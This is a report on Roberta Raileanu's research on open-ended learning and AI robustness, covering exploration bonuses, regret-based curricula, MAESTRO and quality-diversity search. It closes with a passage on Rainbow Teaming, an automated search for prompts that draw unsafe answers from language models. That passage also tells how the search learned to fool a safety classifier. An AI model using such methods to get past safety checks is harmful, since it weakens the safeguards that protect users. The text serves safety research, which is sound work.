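# Roberta Raileanu's research on open-ended learning and the robustness of AI systems

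## Raileanu's work, her collaborators, and what open-endedness means

Roberta Raileanu is a computer scientist who leads the Open-Endedness team at Google DeepMind and is an adjunct professor at University College London (UCL). Much of the research that she and a fairly small group of colleagues have published since 2020 is based on the idea that an AI system should be harder to break if it trains on varied challenges that an algorithm keeps creating to target its current weaknesses, rather than on a list of tasks people wrote in advance. The researchers tried this first on agents in games and simulated worlds, and later on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

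An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Many of the agents in this research learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result and collects a numerical reward, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Raileanu, explains that this is attractive because, once someone can score progress with a number, the agent is not limited to methods people already know and may reach a high score in a way they would never have thought of. The agent may also settle on a trick that works only in the environments where it trained.

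*Generalisation* is the degree to which learned behaviour carries over to cases outside training. A 2021 paper by Raileanu and Rob Fergus, summarised on Raileanu's homepage, examines one way it fails. Reinforcement learning agents often learn both a policy (the rule for choosing the next action) and a value function (a forecast of future reward). When both use the same internal representation, the agent can overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training environments and does worse in new ones.

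*Robustness* is how well a system keeps behaving as intended on inputs, environments or opponents unlike those it trained on, including ones chosen to make it fail. This is a stricter standard than good average performance, because an agent can do well on average in unfamiliar environments and still lose every time to one odd opponent. Robustness matters in practice because the real world keeps changing and has other agents in it, so a learner must cope with variation in both, according to *Mikayel Samvelyan*, the European research network ELLIS's profile of one of Raileanu's collaborators.

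### Career and stated aims

Raileanu studied astrophysics at Princeton and completed a PhD in computer science under Fergus at New York University in 2021. Two internships during her PhD led towards her later work. In the summer of 2019, at Facebook AI Research in London, Tim Rocktäschel advised her on exploration, the problem of getting an agent to try new things when rewards are rare. In the first half of 2021, she worked at DeepMind on unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm designs the training environments, and co-authored the main paper of DeepMind's open-ended learning team. From October 2021 to May 2025, she was a research scientist at Meta, where she started and led the team that enabled the Llama 3 language model to use tools such as a search engine, and later led a team building agents that do AI research. She moved to Google DeepMind in May 2025 and began leading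 its Open-Endedness team that October.

On her homepage, Raileanu says she is interested in algorithms that make "robust sequential decisions in complex environments" while continuing to acquire skills. Her long-term goal is to develop models that can solve many new tasks with little or no supervision, and she says she cares deeply about making such systems "reliable, trustworthy, and aligned with human intentions". The same sentences were on the page when she worked at Meta, before her current job. She states these aims there without arguing how open-ended training would produce aligned systems.

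Raileanu gave a much fuller statement, mostly about science, at the Research and Applied AI Summit in London in June 2026. She described an approach to building AI that makes discoveries across many fields faster than people do. Air Street Press reports that the approach has three parts. The first is reinforcement learning, for problems where progress is measurable. The second is a search that keeps a population of candidate ideas, alters them and selects among them. It scores the ideas for novelty, diversity and interest as well as performance, because the steps that lead to a discovery often look useless beforehand. The third is training an agent on the process of discovery itself, using generated research tasks. Her team's DiscoBench framework can produce more than 400 million of these.

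The difficulty in all three is how to measure success. "The key is, do you have the right signal?" Raileanu asked the audience. Her answer, which she offered as a stopgap, is to let a language model judge what a person would find interesting. She also presented Rainbow Teaming, a method for finding varied prompts that make a language model misbehave, as an earlier use of the same kind of search, applied to safety.

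The CV also lists talks at two events that sound closer to robustness, an Oxford workshop called RobustLLM in July 2024 and the MLCommons Agentic Reliability Evaluation Summit in May 2025. It does not give either talk's title, and Raileanu appears not to have published a developed statement on AI risk.

### The people and the labs

Much of this circle formed around UCL's Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab, which Rocktäschel headed. Its faculty list includes Raileanu as an honorary lecturer, alongside Edward Grefenstette and Jack Parker-Holder. The lab says it studies environments that supply a constant stream of new observations but no reliable reward, so agents often have to create their own curricula, or sequences of training tasks. If nobody has written a curriculum, the learner or a second algorithm must decide what the learner practises next.

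Rocktäschel has publicly tied this agenda to robustness. The abstract of his University of Cambridge talk, *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, lists robust agents that set their own problems and goals as a topic. It also covers the use of open-ended methods with language models, with AI safety as one application.

Mikayel Samvelyan states the link between open-ended learning and robustness most directly. Samvelyan did a PhD at UCL and Meta's research laboratory FAIR between 2020 and 2024, supervised by Rocktäschel, and Raileanu's CV lists Samvelyan among the students she mentored at FAIR. The thesis is titled *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Samvelyan's homepage gives the long-term goal as methods that offer agents endless opportunities to learn, so that they can do an ever wider range of tasks "and become increasingly robust". This goal treats robustness as a result of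 constant learning, whereas Raileanu's published aims mention the two side by side.

The list of papers on that homepage shows Raileanu as a co-author of Rainbow Teaming and of MAESTRO, a 2023 method for training agents against one another. She is not an author of *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), by Samvelyan, Rocktäschel and others, although its title closely matches the theme of this report.

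Samvelyan is now a senior research scientist on Google DeepMind's Open-Endedness team, which Raileanu leads. Rocktäschel, who used to lead the team, has left the company. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* lists him as a co-founder of the start-up, which emerged from stealth in May 2026 and wants to build AI that improves itself.

DARK is now part of the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which joins researchers from Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London. In June 2026 the British government's research funder announced money for BOLD and another new AI laboratory, and the University of Oxford introduced BOLD in *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* names DARK among five groups that BOLD connects "into a single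 lab", and BOLD's leaders write in a recruitment notice, ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), that they have merged their groups.

Rocktäschel has continued his university work since moving to a start-up, as one of BOLD's five leaders. Raileanu is not among the five. They include Jakob Foerster of Oxford, the founding director, who co-wrote MAESTRO and Rainbow Teaming. Antoine Cully, also a leader, is from a robotics group at Imperial that works on quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ from one another.

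### A formal definition of open-endedness

Researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computing used the word "open-ended" for decades but often disagreed about its meaning. The definition that best fits Raileanu's work comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Eight Google DeepMind researchers wrote the paper, including Rocktäschel and Parker-Holder but not Raileanu, who joined the company a year later. The definition does not depend on the large claim in the title.

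A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. The formal definition starts with a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. An artefact can be nearly anything, such as an aircraft design, a research paper, or a successive version of a game-playing program. The observer keeps a statistical model that predicts later artefacts from earlier ones. The symbol $\ell(t,T)$ stands for the observer's error in predicting artefact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artefacts, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over any randomness in the artefacts.

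For novelty, freeze the observer at time $t$ and look ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Whatever future artefact one picks, a less predictable one comes after it. For learnability, fix the artefact and let the observer see more of the history before making its prediction:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

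A longer history must always make the prediction better. A small table of invented errors shows the two conditions at once.

| Artefacts seen so far | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Novelty requires that, along each row, every error is eventually followed by a higher one further to the right. The error can still dip along the way, as it does at the fifth artefact. Learnability requires the error to fall at every step down each column.

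The formulas account for whether artefacts are interesting only through the error measure, which the observer chooses by deciding which features are worth predicting. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix this measure without knowledge of the system, because otherwise the observer could ignore the artefacts and call anything open-ended.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In the paper's example, a system designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but incomprehensible, a student of aerospace engineering would find them new and instructive, and an alien with vast engineering knowledge might understand them perfectly and find nothing new. The system is therefore open-ended only to the student.

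Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, but Hughes and colleagues argue that the claim becomes objective once someone names the observer, because one can then measure how well that observer predicts the artefacts. They suggest asking people, asking a language model, or fitting a predictive model as the artefacts arrive.

They wrote a position paper, however, and present no such measurements. They also concede that the learnability condition is strict, since a single unhelpful artefact breaks it, and they sketch a looser version that allows a small probability of failure.

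### Noise, fixed benchmarks and self-play

Random noise is a problem for any definition based on surprise. It is also a problem for agents, since one rewarded for encountering the unpredictable may seek out a source of static. Hughes and colleagues mention this danger when discussing research on curiosity, and there they cite Raileanu and Rocktäschel's 2020 work on exploration.

According to the paper, a television showing uniform random noise fails the definition because it is learnable but does not stay novel. The observer can learn the *distribution* of the noise better and better, but once its model has converged, only irreducible chance remains. Under the formula as written, the noise fails even before the model converges, because a frozen observer has the same expected error on every future frame, so no frame is less predictable than another. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary,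 unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, since each switch can bring a surprise but past channels don't help the observer predict the next.

A fixed benchmark, a test that does not change, fails the novelty criterion because it eventually runs out of new problems. Working through some of the problems may well help with the others. Hughes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models trained on a fixed dataset, since an observer able to model the data will eventually find nothing new in it. They acknowledge, however, that developers do retrain models on fresh data, and that a human reader may run out of memory before running out of material.

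Generated tasks can also stop producing novelty. The paper's example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on tasks from a space of 25 billion variants, with priority given to those it could learn the most from. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it *finitely* open-ended, and attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the task space and the limited size of the agent's network.

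Self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other or with copies of themselves, does better. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the artefacts are the successive policies. Expert players found its moves surprising and could improve their own results by studying them, yet further training kept producing policies that beat people who had learned from the earlier ones. AlphaGo therefore counts as open-ended for a human expert, though only within Go. It would never count as open-ended for an oracle that already knew perfect play, and it stops being open-ended for an average player, who eventually can no longer learn from it.

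Self-play also shows that an open-ended system may not be robust. Other researchers used adversarial search, which looks for an opponent's weaknesses, against reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. They found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues conclude, "Novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage." A system can keep producing new and instructive play for as long as it trains without ever reaching the positions in which an amateur could beat it.

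## Training agents on tasks that an algorithm generates

An agent that always trains in the same environment can score well by memorising it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) demonstrated this in *RIDE* with a maze full of obstacles. An ordinary reinforcement learning program and two standard exploration methods all learned to solve the maze when its layout stayed the same in every episode (one attempt at the task), but none did when the layout changed between episodes.

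Rare rewards make learning even harder. If an agent is rewarded only at the exit of a maze, it may never get there by moving at random, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. Researchers can keep the tasks the same and add a reward for exploring, or they can change which tasks the agent practises. Raileanu has worked on both approaches, starting with exploration.

### Rewards for exploring

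Two kinds of exploration bonus were common in 2020. Count-based bonuses reward an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited, and curiosity bonuses reward it for outcomes it failed to predict. Raileanu and Rocktäschel argued that both work poorly in mazes that keep changing. Almost every state there is new, if only because the walls have a different texture, so a count-based bonus gives the agent little guidance. A curiosity bonus shrinks as the agent's predictions improve and can leave it with no reason to explore further.

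RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, instead pays the agent for changing its surroundings. The bonus for the action taken at step $t$ is

$$r^i_t = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N_{ep}(s_{t+1})}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\phi$ is a neural network's compressed description of a state, so the numerator measures how much the agent's action changed that description. $N_{ep}$ is the number of visits to the new state during the current episode. Without this count, an agent could collect bonuses indefinitely by opening and closing the same door. The network learns its descriptions by predicting the next description from the current one and the action, and by predicting the action from two consecutive descriptions. Neither task trains the network to encode things the agent cannot influence, which keeps the agent from seeking out random noise.

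Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents in ten-room mazes with no reward except each method's exploration bonus. In a fixed maze, the RIDE agent reached the tenth room, the count-based agent the ninth and a curiosity-driven agent the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, the RIDE agent still explored all ten rooms, while the count-based agent reached only the fourth and the curiosity-driven agent the second. RIDE's advantage largely disappeared in fixed environments with richer images. On the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, all the methods, including plain reinforcement learning, did about equally well.

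RIDE's bonus also treats useful and harmful changes the same. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggested that later algorithms might learn to distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, so that an agent explores safely.

### AMIGo: a teacher that sets goals

In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Raileanu, Tenenbaum, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020) kept the mazes but added a stream of intermediate goals. AMIGo consists of two neural networks, a teacher that proposes goals and a student that acts in the maze. The system generates its own curriculum, which adjusts to what the student can do.

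At the start of an episode, the teacher takes the maze as input and picks one tile. The student's goal is to change what is on that tile by stepping onto it, picking up a key or opening a door. It earns a reward for doing so, and a larger one if it is quick. The teacher then picks another tile. Whenever the student completes the maze's real task, both networks also receive the reward for that task.

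The teacher's own reward depends on how long the student took:

$$r^T = \begin{cases} +0.7 & \text{if } t^+ \ge t^* \\ -0.3 & \text{if } t^+ < t^* \end{cases}$$

Here $t^+$ is the number of steps the student took to reach the goal, or 0 if it never did, and $t^*$ is a threshold. If the threshold is 10, a goal that takes the student 14 steps gives the teacher a reward of 0.7, while a goal that takes 4 steps or is impossible gives it a reward of −0.3. The teacher therefore gets the most reward by setting goals that the student can reach, but not quickly. The threshold rises by one after the student reaches ten goals in a row that each take more than $t^*$ steps.

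In one training run, the teacher first chose nearby tiles, then goals that required crossing rooms and opening doors, and later goals that involved clearing obstacles. Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on six tasks in MiniGrid, simple grid worlds whose layout changes every episode. The scores below are average rewards at the end of training, where 1 is close to the maximum. RND is a novelty bonus based on the error in predicting a random network's output, and ICM is a curiosity bonus.

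| Task | AMIGo | RIDE | RND | Count-based | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Obstructed maze, medium-hard | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

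Plain reinforcement learning scored zero on all six tasks, as did an earlier method in which one policy sets challenges for another. AMIGo had no advantage on the medium tasks, but it was the only method to score above zero on the hardest two. It was also unreliable there. The 0.17 average comes from five runs with a standard deviation of 0.34, which one run at 0.85 and four at zero would produce.

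### Choosing tasks by regret

AMIGo's teacher measures difficulty by the number of steps the agent takes, which suits goals inside a maze. Unsupervised environment design applies a similar idea to whole environments and needs a more general measure. The simplest approach is domain randomisation, which draws environments at random. Another is to pick the environments where the agent scores worst, but this tends to select ones that are impossible to solve.

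*Regret* avoids that trap. It is the gap between the best score achievable on a task and the score the agent gets. Take three mazes, the last of which has no path to its exit:

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that selects for the highest regret would choose maze B, where the agent has the most room to improve, rather than maze C, where the agent scores lowest and can learn nothing.

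Regret also comes with a theoretical guarantee, proved by Michael Dennis and others in 2020 and restated by Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*. Treat training as a game in which the teacher picks environments to maximise regret and the student tries to minimise it. Suppose the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The student's policy then satisfies

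$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi'} \max_{\theta} \left[ V_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V_\theta(\pi') \right]$$

where $\theta$ is an environment, $V_\theta$ is the expected score in it and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for it. In words, no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. This is a statement about robustness, because it concerns the environment where the agent falls furthest short, however rare that environment is.

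The guarantee has two demanding conditions. First, training must reach the equilibrium, and Samvelyan and colleagues say it is an open question when their algorithm provably does so. Second, the teacher must be able to measure regret, which requires knowing the best possible score. Researchers can calculate that score in a toy maze but have to estimate it in most environments. The guarantee also covers only environments that the teacher can generate.

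### MAESTRO and XLand

In competitive games, a task includes an opponent as well as an environment. An open field may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may favour a defensive one. MAESTRO, which Raileanu co-wrote, therefore chooses the two together. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the reason with a table of regrets for three opponents and four environments:

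| Opponent | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Opponent C has the highest average regret of the opponents, and environment 3 has the highest of the four environments. Choosing the opponent and the environment separately therefore pairs C with 3, which has a regret of 0.4, and misses the pairing of opponent A with environment 1, which has a regret of 0.6.

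MAESTRO's opponents are frozen copies of the student from earlier in training. Each copy has its own store of up to 1,000 environments in which the student showed high regret against it. The algorithm favours the opponent whose store holds the highest regret, but gives every other opponent a small chance of selection so that the student does not forget how to beat them. About half the time, the student trains on a stored environment. Otherwise the algorithm generates a random one, estimates the student's regret there and decides whether to store it. If the opponents kept learning, the regret estimates would soon go out of date.

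Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a two-car racing game and on LaserTag, a grid game in which two players hunt each other while seeing only a small area ahead. They compared it with six combinations of existing methods, pairing two ways of choosing environments with three kinds of self-play. The agents trained only on generated levels, then played each other on 13 LaserTag levels designed by people and 21 Formula 1 tracks. Each pair of methods played 6,500 episodes of LaserTag and 2,625 of racing. MAESTRO outperformed all six combinations in both games. On a smaller set of four levels and three tracks, it also beat agents that had trained for the same number of updates on only the level or track being tested.

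The generated levels changed as the agents improved. At first, LaserTag grids grew larger and gained more walls. Once stronger opponents joined the population, the algorithm favoured small, crowded grids, where players met sooner and more often.

These results are good evidence that the agents coped with unfamiliar levels and opponents. They are weaker evidence about deliberate attack, because the rival agents came from other training methods and nobody had trained them to exploit a finished MAESTRO agent the way researchers trained opponents to exploit the Go programs. Elsewhere in the thesis, Samvelyan searched for such weaknesses in agents that play football.

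DeepMind had already tried generated tasks on a much larger scale. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and 15 co-authors, including Raileanu, trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world. An XLand task combines a landscape, a set of other players and a goal for each player. Goals are built from simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen.

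The agent trained on 700,000 games, while the algorithm kept adjusting the mix of tasks in response to the agent's performance. This improved learning a great deal compared with drawing tasks uniformly at random. The algorithm chose tasks using hand-written rules rather than regret. In tests on games excluded from training, the agent met the modest standard of earning some reward in every level that a person could solve. It also did well at hide and seek and capture the flag without having practised either. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful, not as the best for any particular task. For instance, it would experiment with objects until it recognised that it had reached its goal.

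### How well the estimates track regret

The main objection to regret-based training is that the teacher has no access to the true regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two estimates that most methods use. Jakob Foerster, a co-author of this critique, had also worked on MAESTRO.

One estimate of regret takes the highest score the agent has ever had on a level and subtracts the agent's forecast of its score. If the agent has never solved a solvable maze, its highest score is 0, so this estimate will be close to 0 although the true regret is 1. The other estimate averages the amounts by which results exceeded the agent's forecasts. Both estimates depend on the accuracy of those forecasts.

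Rutherford and colleagues tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulation of robots that navigate using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and checked which ones the estimates ranked highly. The first estimate correlated slightly with the agent's success rate and not at all with how much the agent stood to learn. The second correlated weakly with learning potential, but was so noisy that it also gave high rankings to levels the agent had mastered. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. When several robots shared a level, the leading regret-based methods did no better than random sampling.

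Their remedy replaces regret with *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent solves a level. If the scores in the earlier maze example are success rates, maze A has a learnability of 0.09, maze B 0.24 and maze C 0, so the teacher again picks B. The two measures give opposite results for a solvable maze that the agent always fails. Its regret is 1, the highest possible, but its learnability is 0, because an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

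The method, Sampling For Learnability, tests the current agent on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels before the search repeats. To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each agent did worst, and tested it again on those. The methods performed about equally when averaged over all levels of single-robot JaxNav, but Sampling For Learnability did clearly better on the worst levels. It also did best on the worst levels of MiniGrid, where a conventional test on hand-designed levels had shown little difference between most of the methods.

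The same experiments support the theory behind regret. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues could calculate something close to true regret by restricting the search to solvable levels. A teacher that used this calculation matched their own method, so the problem seems to be how regret is usually estimated. Learnability applies only to tasks with a definite success or failure and predictable dynamics, and it requires many extra trial runs. It also depends on random generation producing usable levels, which may be unlikely in a very large space of environments.

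This weakens the theoretical case for MAESTRO, which used the first estimate for LaserTag and the second for racing. Its tournament victories are still valid, but the guarantee doesn't explain them. Rutherford and colleagues did not test MAESTRO itself. The way it chose opponents seems to have helped even with imperfect estimates, since a version that chose them at random did worse.

### Why agents fail in new environments

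Generating better tasks helps only if the agent can apply what it learns in other settings. Raileanu has studied whether agents can do this, beginning with how much they explore their surroundings. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) uses a five-by-five grid as its main example. During training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach the next corner along the same edge. In the test, it starts from a corner on the opposite edge.

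Jiang and colleagues compared two agents that learned in the same way but explored differently. One mostly took the action it thought best and occasionally a random one. The other favoured actions it had seldom tried. Both soon found the best route in training, but only the second reliably found the best route from the new corner. The first had learned little about squares away from its usual path. The agents stored a separate value for each action in each square instead of using a neural network, so a flawed representation of the grid cannot explain the first agent's failure.

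Larger environments need a better measure of what the agent doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues trained several copies of the network's final layer, each of which predicts a range of possible scores. Disagreement between the copies indicates ignorance that more experience could remove. The width of the predicted range indicates chance, including the agent's uncertainty about which level it is in. Their method, EDE, sends the agent towards disagreement alone:

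$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \left[ Q(s,a) + \varphi\, \hat{\sigma}_{\text{epi}}(s,a) \right]$$

where $Q$ is the expected score of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat{\sigma}_{\text{epi}}$ is the disagreement and $\varphi$ sets how much weight it gets. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games with generated levels, EDE's median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of the method it builds on. An agent that pursued both kinds of uncertainty did significantly worse.

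*Explore-Go* (2024) agrees with Jiang and colleagues that exploration helps, but disputes part of their explanation. In the small grid, an exploring agent can visit the test's starting square during training, but in Procgen it often can't visit the test states. Exploration must therefore help there by teaching the network to treat similar situations alike. *Explore-Go* counts this as an implicit form of representation learning, which Jiang and colleagues had wanted to look beyond.

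An agent that learns only from recordings cannot explore. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mediratta, You and colleagues, including Raileanu, compared such *offline* learners with agents that interact with their environment. They recorded a million steps of expert play on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested the learners on 100 other levels. Every offline method did worse than the reinforcement learning agent that had produced the recordings. The best offline method was behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. It also beat more sophisticated offline methods when half the data came from a weaker player.

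That second result reversed an earlier finding that the sophisticated methods match or beat imitation. Mediratta and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding on most games when they trained and tested on a single level with mixed-quality data. A ranking of methods in one fixed environment may therefore not hold in new ones. Adding recordings from more levels significantly improved results on unfamiliar levels, but adding more data alone did not. The two studies are consistent, since recordings of an expert contain few of the awkward positions that an exploring agent gets into and learns to escape.

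A more recent method is designed to recover some of that experience without returning to the real environment. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses recorded play to train a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to each action. The agent then practises inside this model from starting points that an algorithm selects. The resulting agents beat leading offline methods on unfamiliar levels of all seven Procgen games tested. Selecting the starting points improved scores by up to 56% over a version with practice episodes of fixed length, although each figure is an average of only three runs.

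## Searching for a varied set of failures in language models

The curricula described so far give an agent tasks it can learn from. A developer with a finished model may instead want a list of the situations in which it fails. A search that returned only the worst failure, or a hundred rewordings of the same failure, would be of little use for this.

*Quality-diversity search* seeks a collection of good solutions that differ from one another in chosen respects. In a search for failures, a good solution is an input that makes the model fail. Ordinary optimisation seeks the single best solution, and often gets stuck on one that is only better than its close neighbours. Pure novelty search ignores performance and collects behaviours unlike those already found.

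In quality-diversity search, a function $d(x)$ describes the features of a solution $x$, and another function, $f(x)$, measures how good it is, known as its *fitness*. For every combination of features $z$, the search looks for

$$x^*_z = \arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

which is the best solution among those with these features.

### How MAP-Elites works

MAP-Elites is a simple way to do this, and *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes it in detail. The method uses a grid called the *archive* to keep the best solution found for each combination of features. A person chooses the features and decides how finely to divide them.

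Suppose someone wants trivia questions that a language model gets wrong, sorted by topic and length. In this invented archive, each number is the share of attempts in which the model answers the stored question wrongly:

| Topic | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Food | empty | 0.2 |

The algorithm starts with random questions. It then repeatedly picks a stored question at random, alters it, and measures the new question's topic, length and error rate. The new question goes into the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a question with a lower error rate.

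Suppose the algorithm alters the long geography question and gets a short food question with an error rate of 0.4, which fills the empty cell. If it next produces a long geography question with an error rate of 0.5, it discards that question because the one already in the cell has an error rate of 0.6. An ordinary optimiser would keep only the 0.6 question, while a novelty search might keep an easy question just because it was unusual.

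The food question in this example came from a geography question. Mouret and Clune argue that such jumps between cells help, since the best route to a solution may pass through solutions of another kind. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. They also warn that a cell may stay empty because no solution exists or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell in an archive of failures therefore doesn't show that the model is safe there.

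### Finding a football agent's mistakes

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applies MAP-Elites to TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had outperformed earlier programs by a wide margin. The method, MADRID, looks for situations in which TiZero makes mistakes.

Each solution was a starting position for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The archive divided the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball was. It had a separate copy of this grid for each of 51 reference players, which were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. MADRID repeatedly took a stored position, moved the players and ball by small random amounts, and estimated TiZero's regret, the gap between the best achievable score and its own:

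$$\text{estimated regret} = V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

Here $V(A,B)$ is 1 if $A$ scores, −1 if $B$ scores and 0 if neither does within 128 steps, and MADRID averages the result over four attempts. If the reference player always scores against TiZero from some position, and neither side scores when TiZero plays a copy of itself, the estimated regret is 1. The estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, which is higher wherever the best possible player would do better than the imperfect reference players.

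MADRID compares results that the players actually achieved, so it avoids a weakness that Rutherford and colleagues found in other regret estimates, which depend on an agent's forecasts of its own score. With four attempts, though, an estimate can still be high by luck, and a search that keeps the highest estimates will keep some of these.

In about 90% of the archived positions, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. A version of the search that kept an archive but drew every new position from scratch did about as well at first, then fell behind. Because the positions were artificial, the results don't show how often TiZero would make these mistakes in an ordinary match. Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these positions to future work.

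### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan ends the thesis chapter on MADRID by asking whether a similar approach could work in areas where robustness affects billions of users. In the next chapter, Samvelyan tries such an approach on language models.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately probing a system for failures so that people can measure and repair them. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, automated it by building an archive of prompts that draw unsafe responses. Raileanu is the last of the 12 authors, a place that often goes to a senior researcher. The main archive had ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, making 100 cells. Each iteration of the search goes as follows:

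1. Pick a stored prompt at random.
2. Choose a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
3. Have a language model, the Mutator, rewrite the prompt to fit the destination's risk category and then its attack style. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Give the new prompt to the model under test, the Target.
5. Have a Judge model compare the Target's response with its response to the prompt already in the destination cell, and pick the more unsafe one.
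6. Keep the prompt that drew that response.

MAP-Elites alters a solution and then assigns it to a cell. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first, which avoids relying on a classifier that might mislabel prompts and keeps the Mutator from skipping whole categories. However, each prompt is labeled with its intended category, which may not match its actual content.

### Why the Judge compares responses

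An early version of Rainbow Teaming had no Judge and instead scored prompts by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Samvelyan recalls that the search began to fool this classifier as well as the Target. Some prompts were so unusual that the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't elicit unsafe responses.

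An experiment in the Rainbow Teaming paper shows the same problem. One version of the search used scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and another used the Judge. The first version did better when evaluated by Llama Guard but worse when evaluated by GPT-4, which was not used in the search. It also soon stopped improving, because no new prompt could beat one that already had the maximum score of 1. The second version kept finding replacements because the Judge makes comparisons, which have no maximum.

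The Judge is also a language model, and a search could in principle learn to fool it too. Samvelyan claims only that it was more resilient. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore measured success with GPT-4 and Llama Guard, and four of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand as a check. The four agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% and with Llama Guard 78%.

The paper also ties the method to regret-based training, saying that its fitness score "coincides with regret" because a high score implies that some other prompt would draw a less harmful response. In the maze examples, however, regret compared an agent's score with the best possible score on the *same* task. The two ideas agree if the Target could always have refused. If its response is unsafe with probability $u$, its safety score is $1-u$, the best possible score is 1, and regret is $1-(1-u)=u$. The worst-case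 guarantee for regret does not apply, because it requires a student that keeps learning until neither side can improve, and the Target stays fixed throughout the search.

### Success rates and what they leave out

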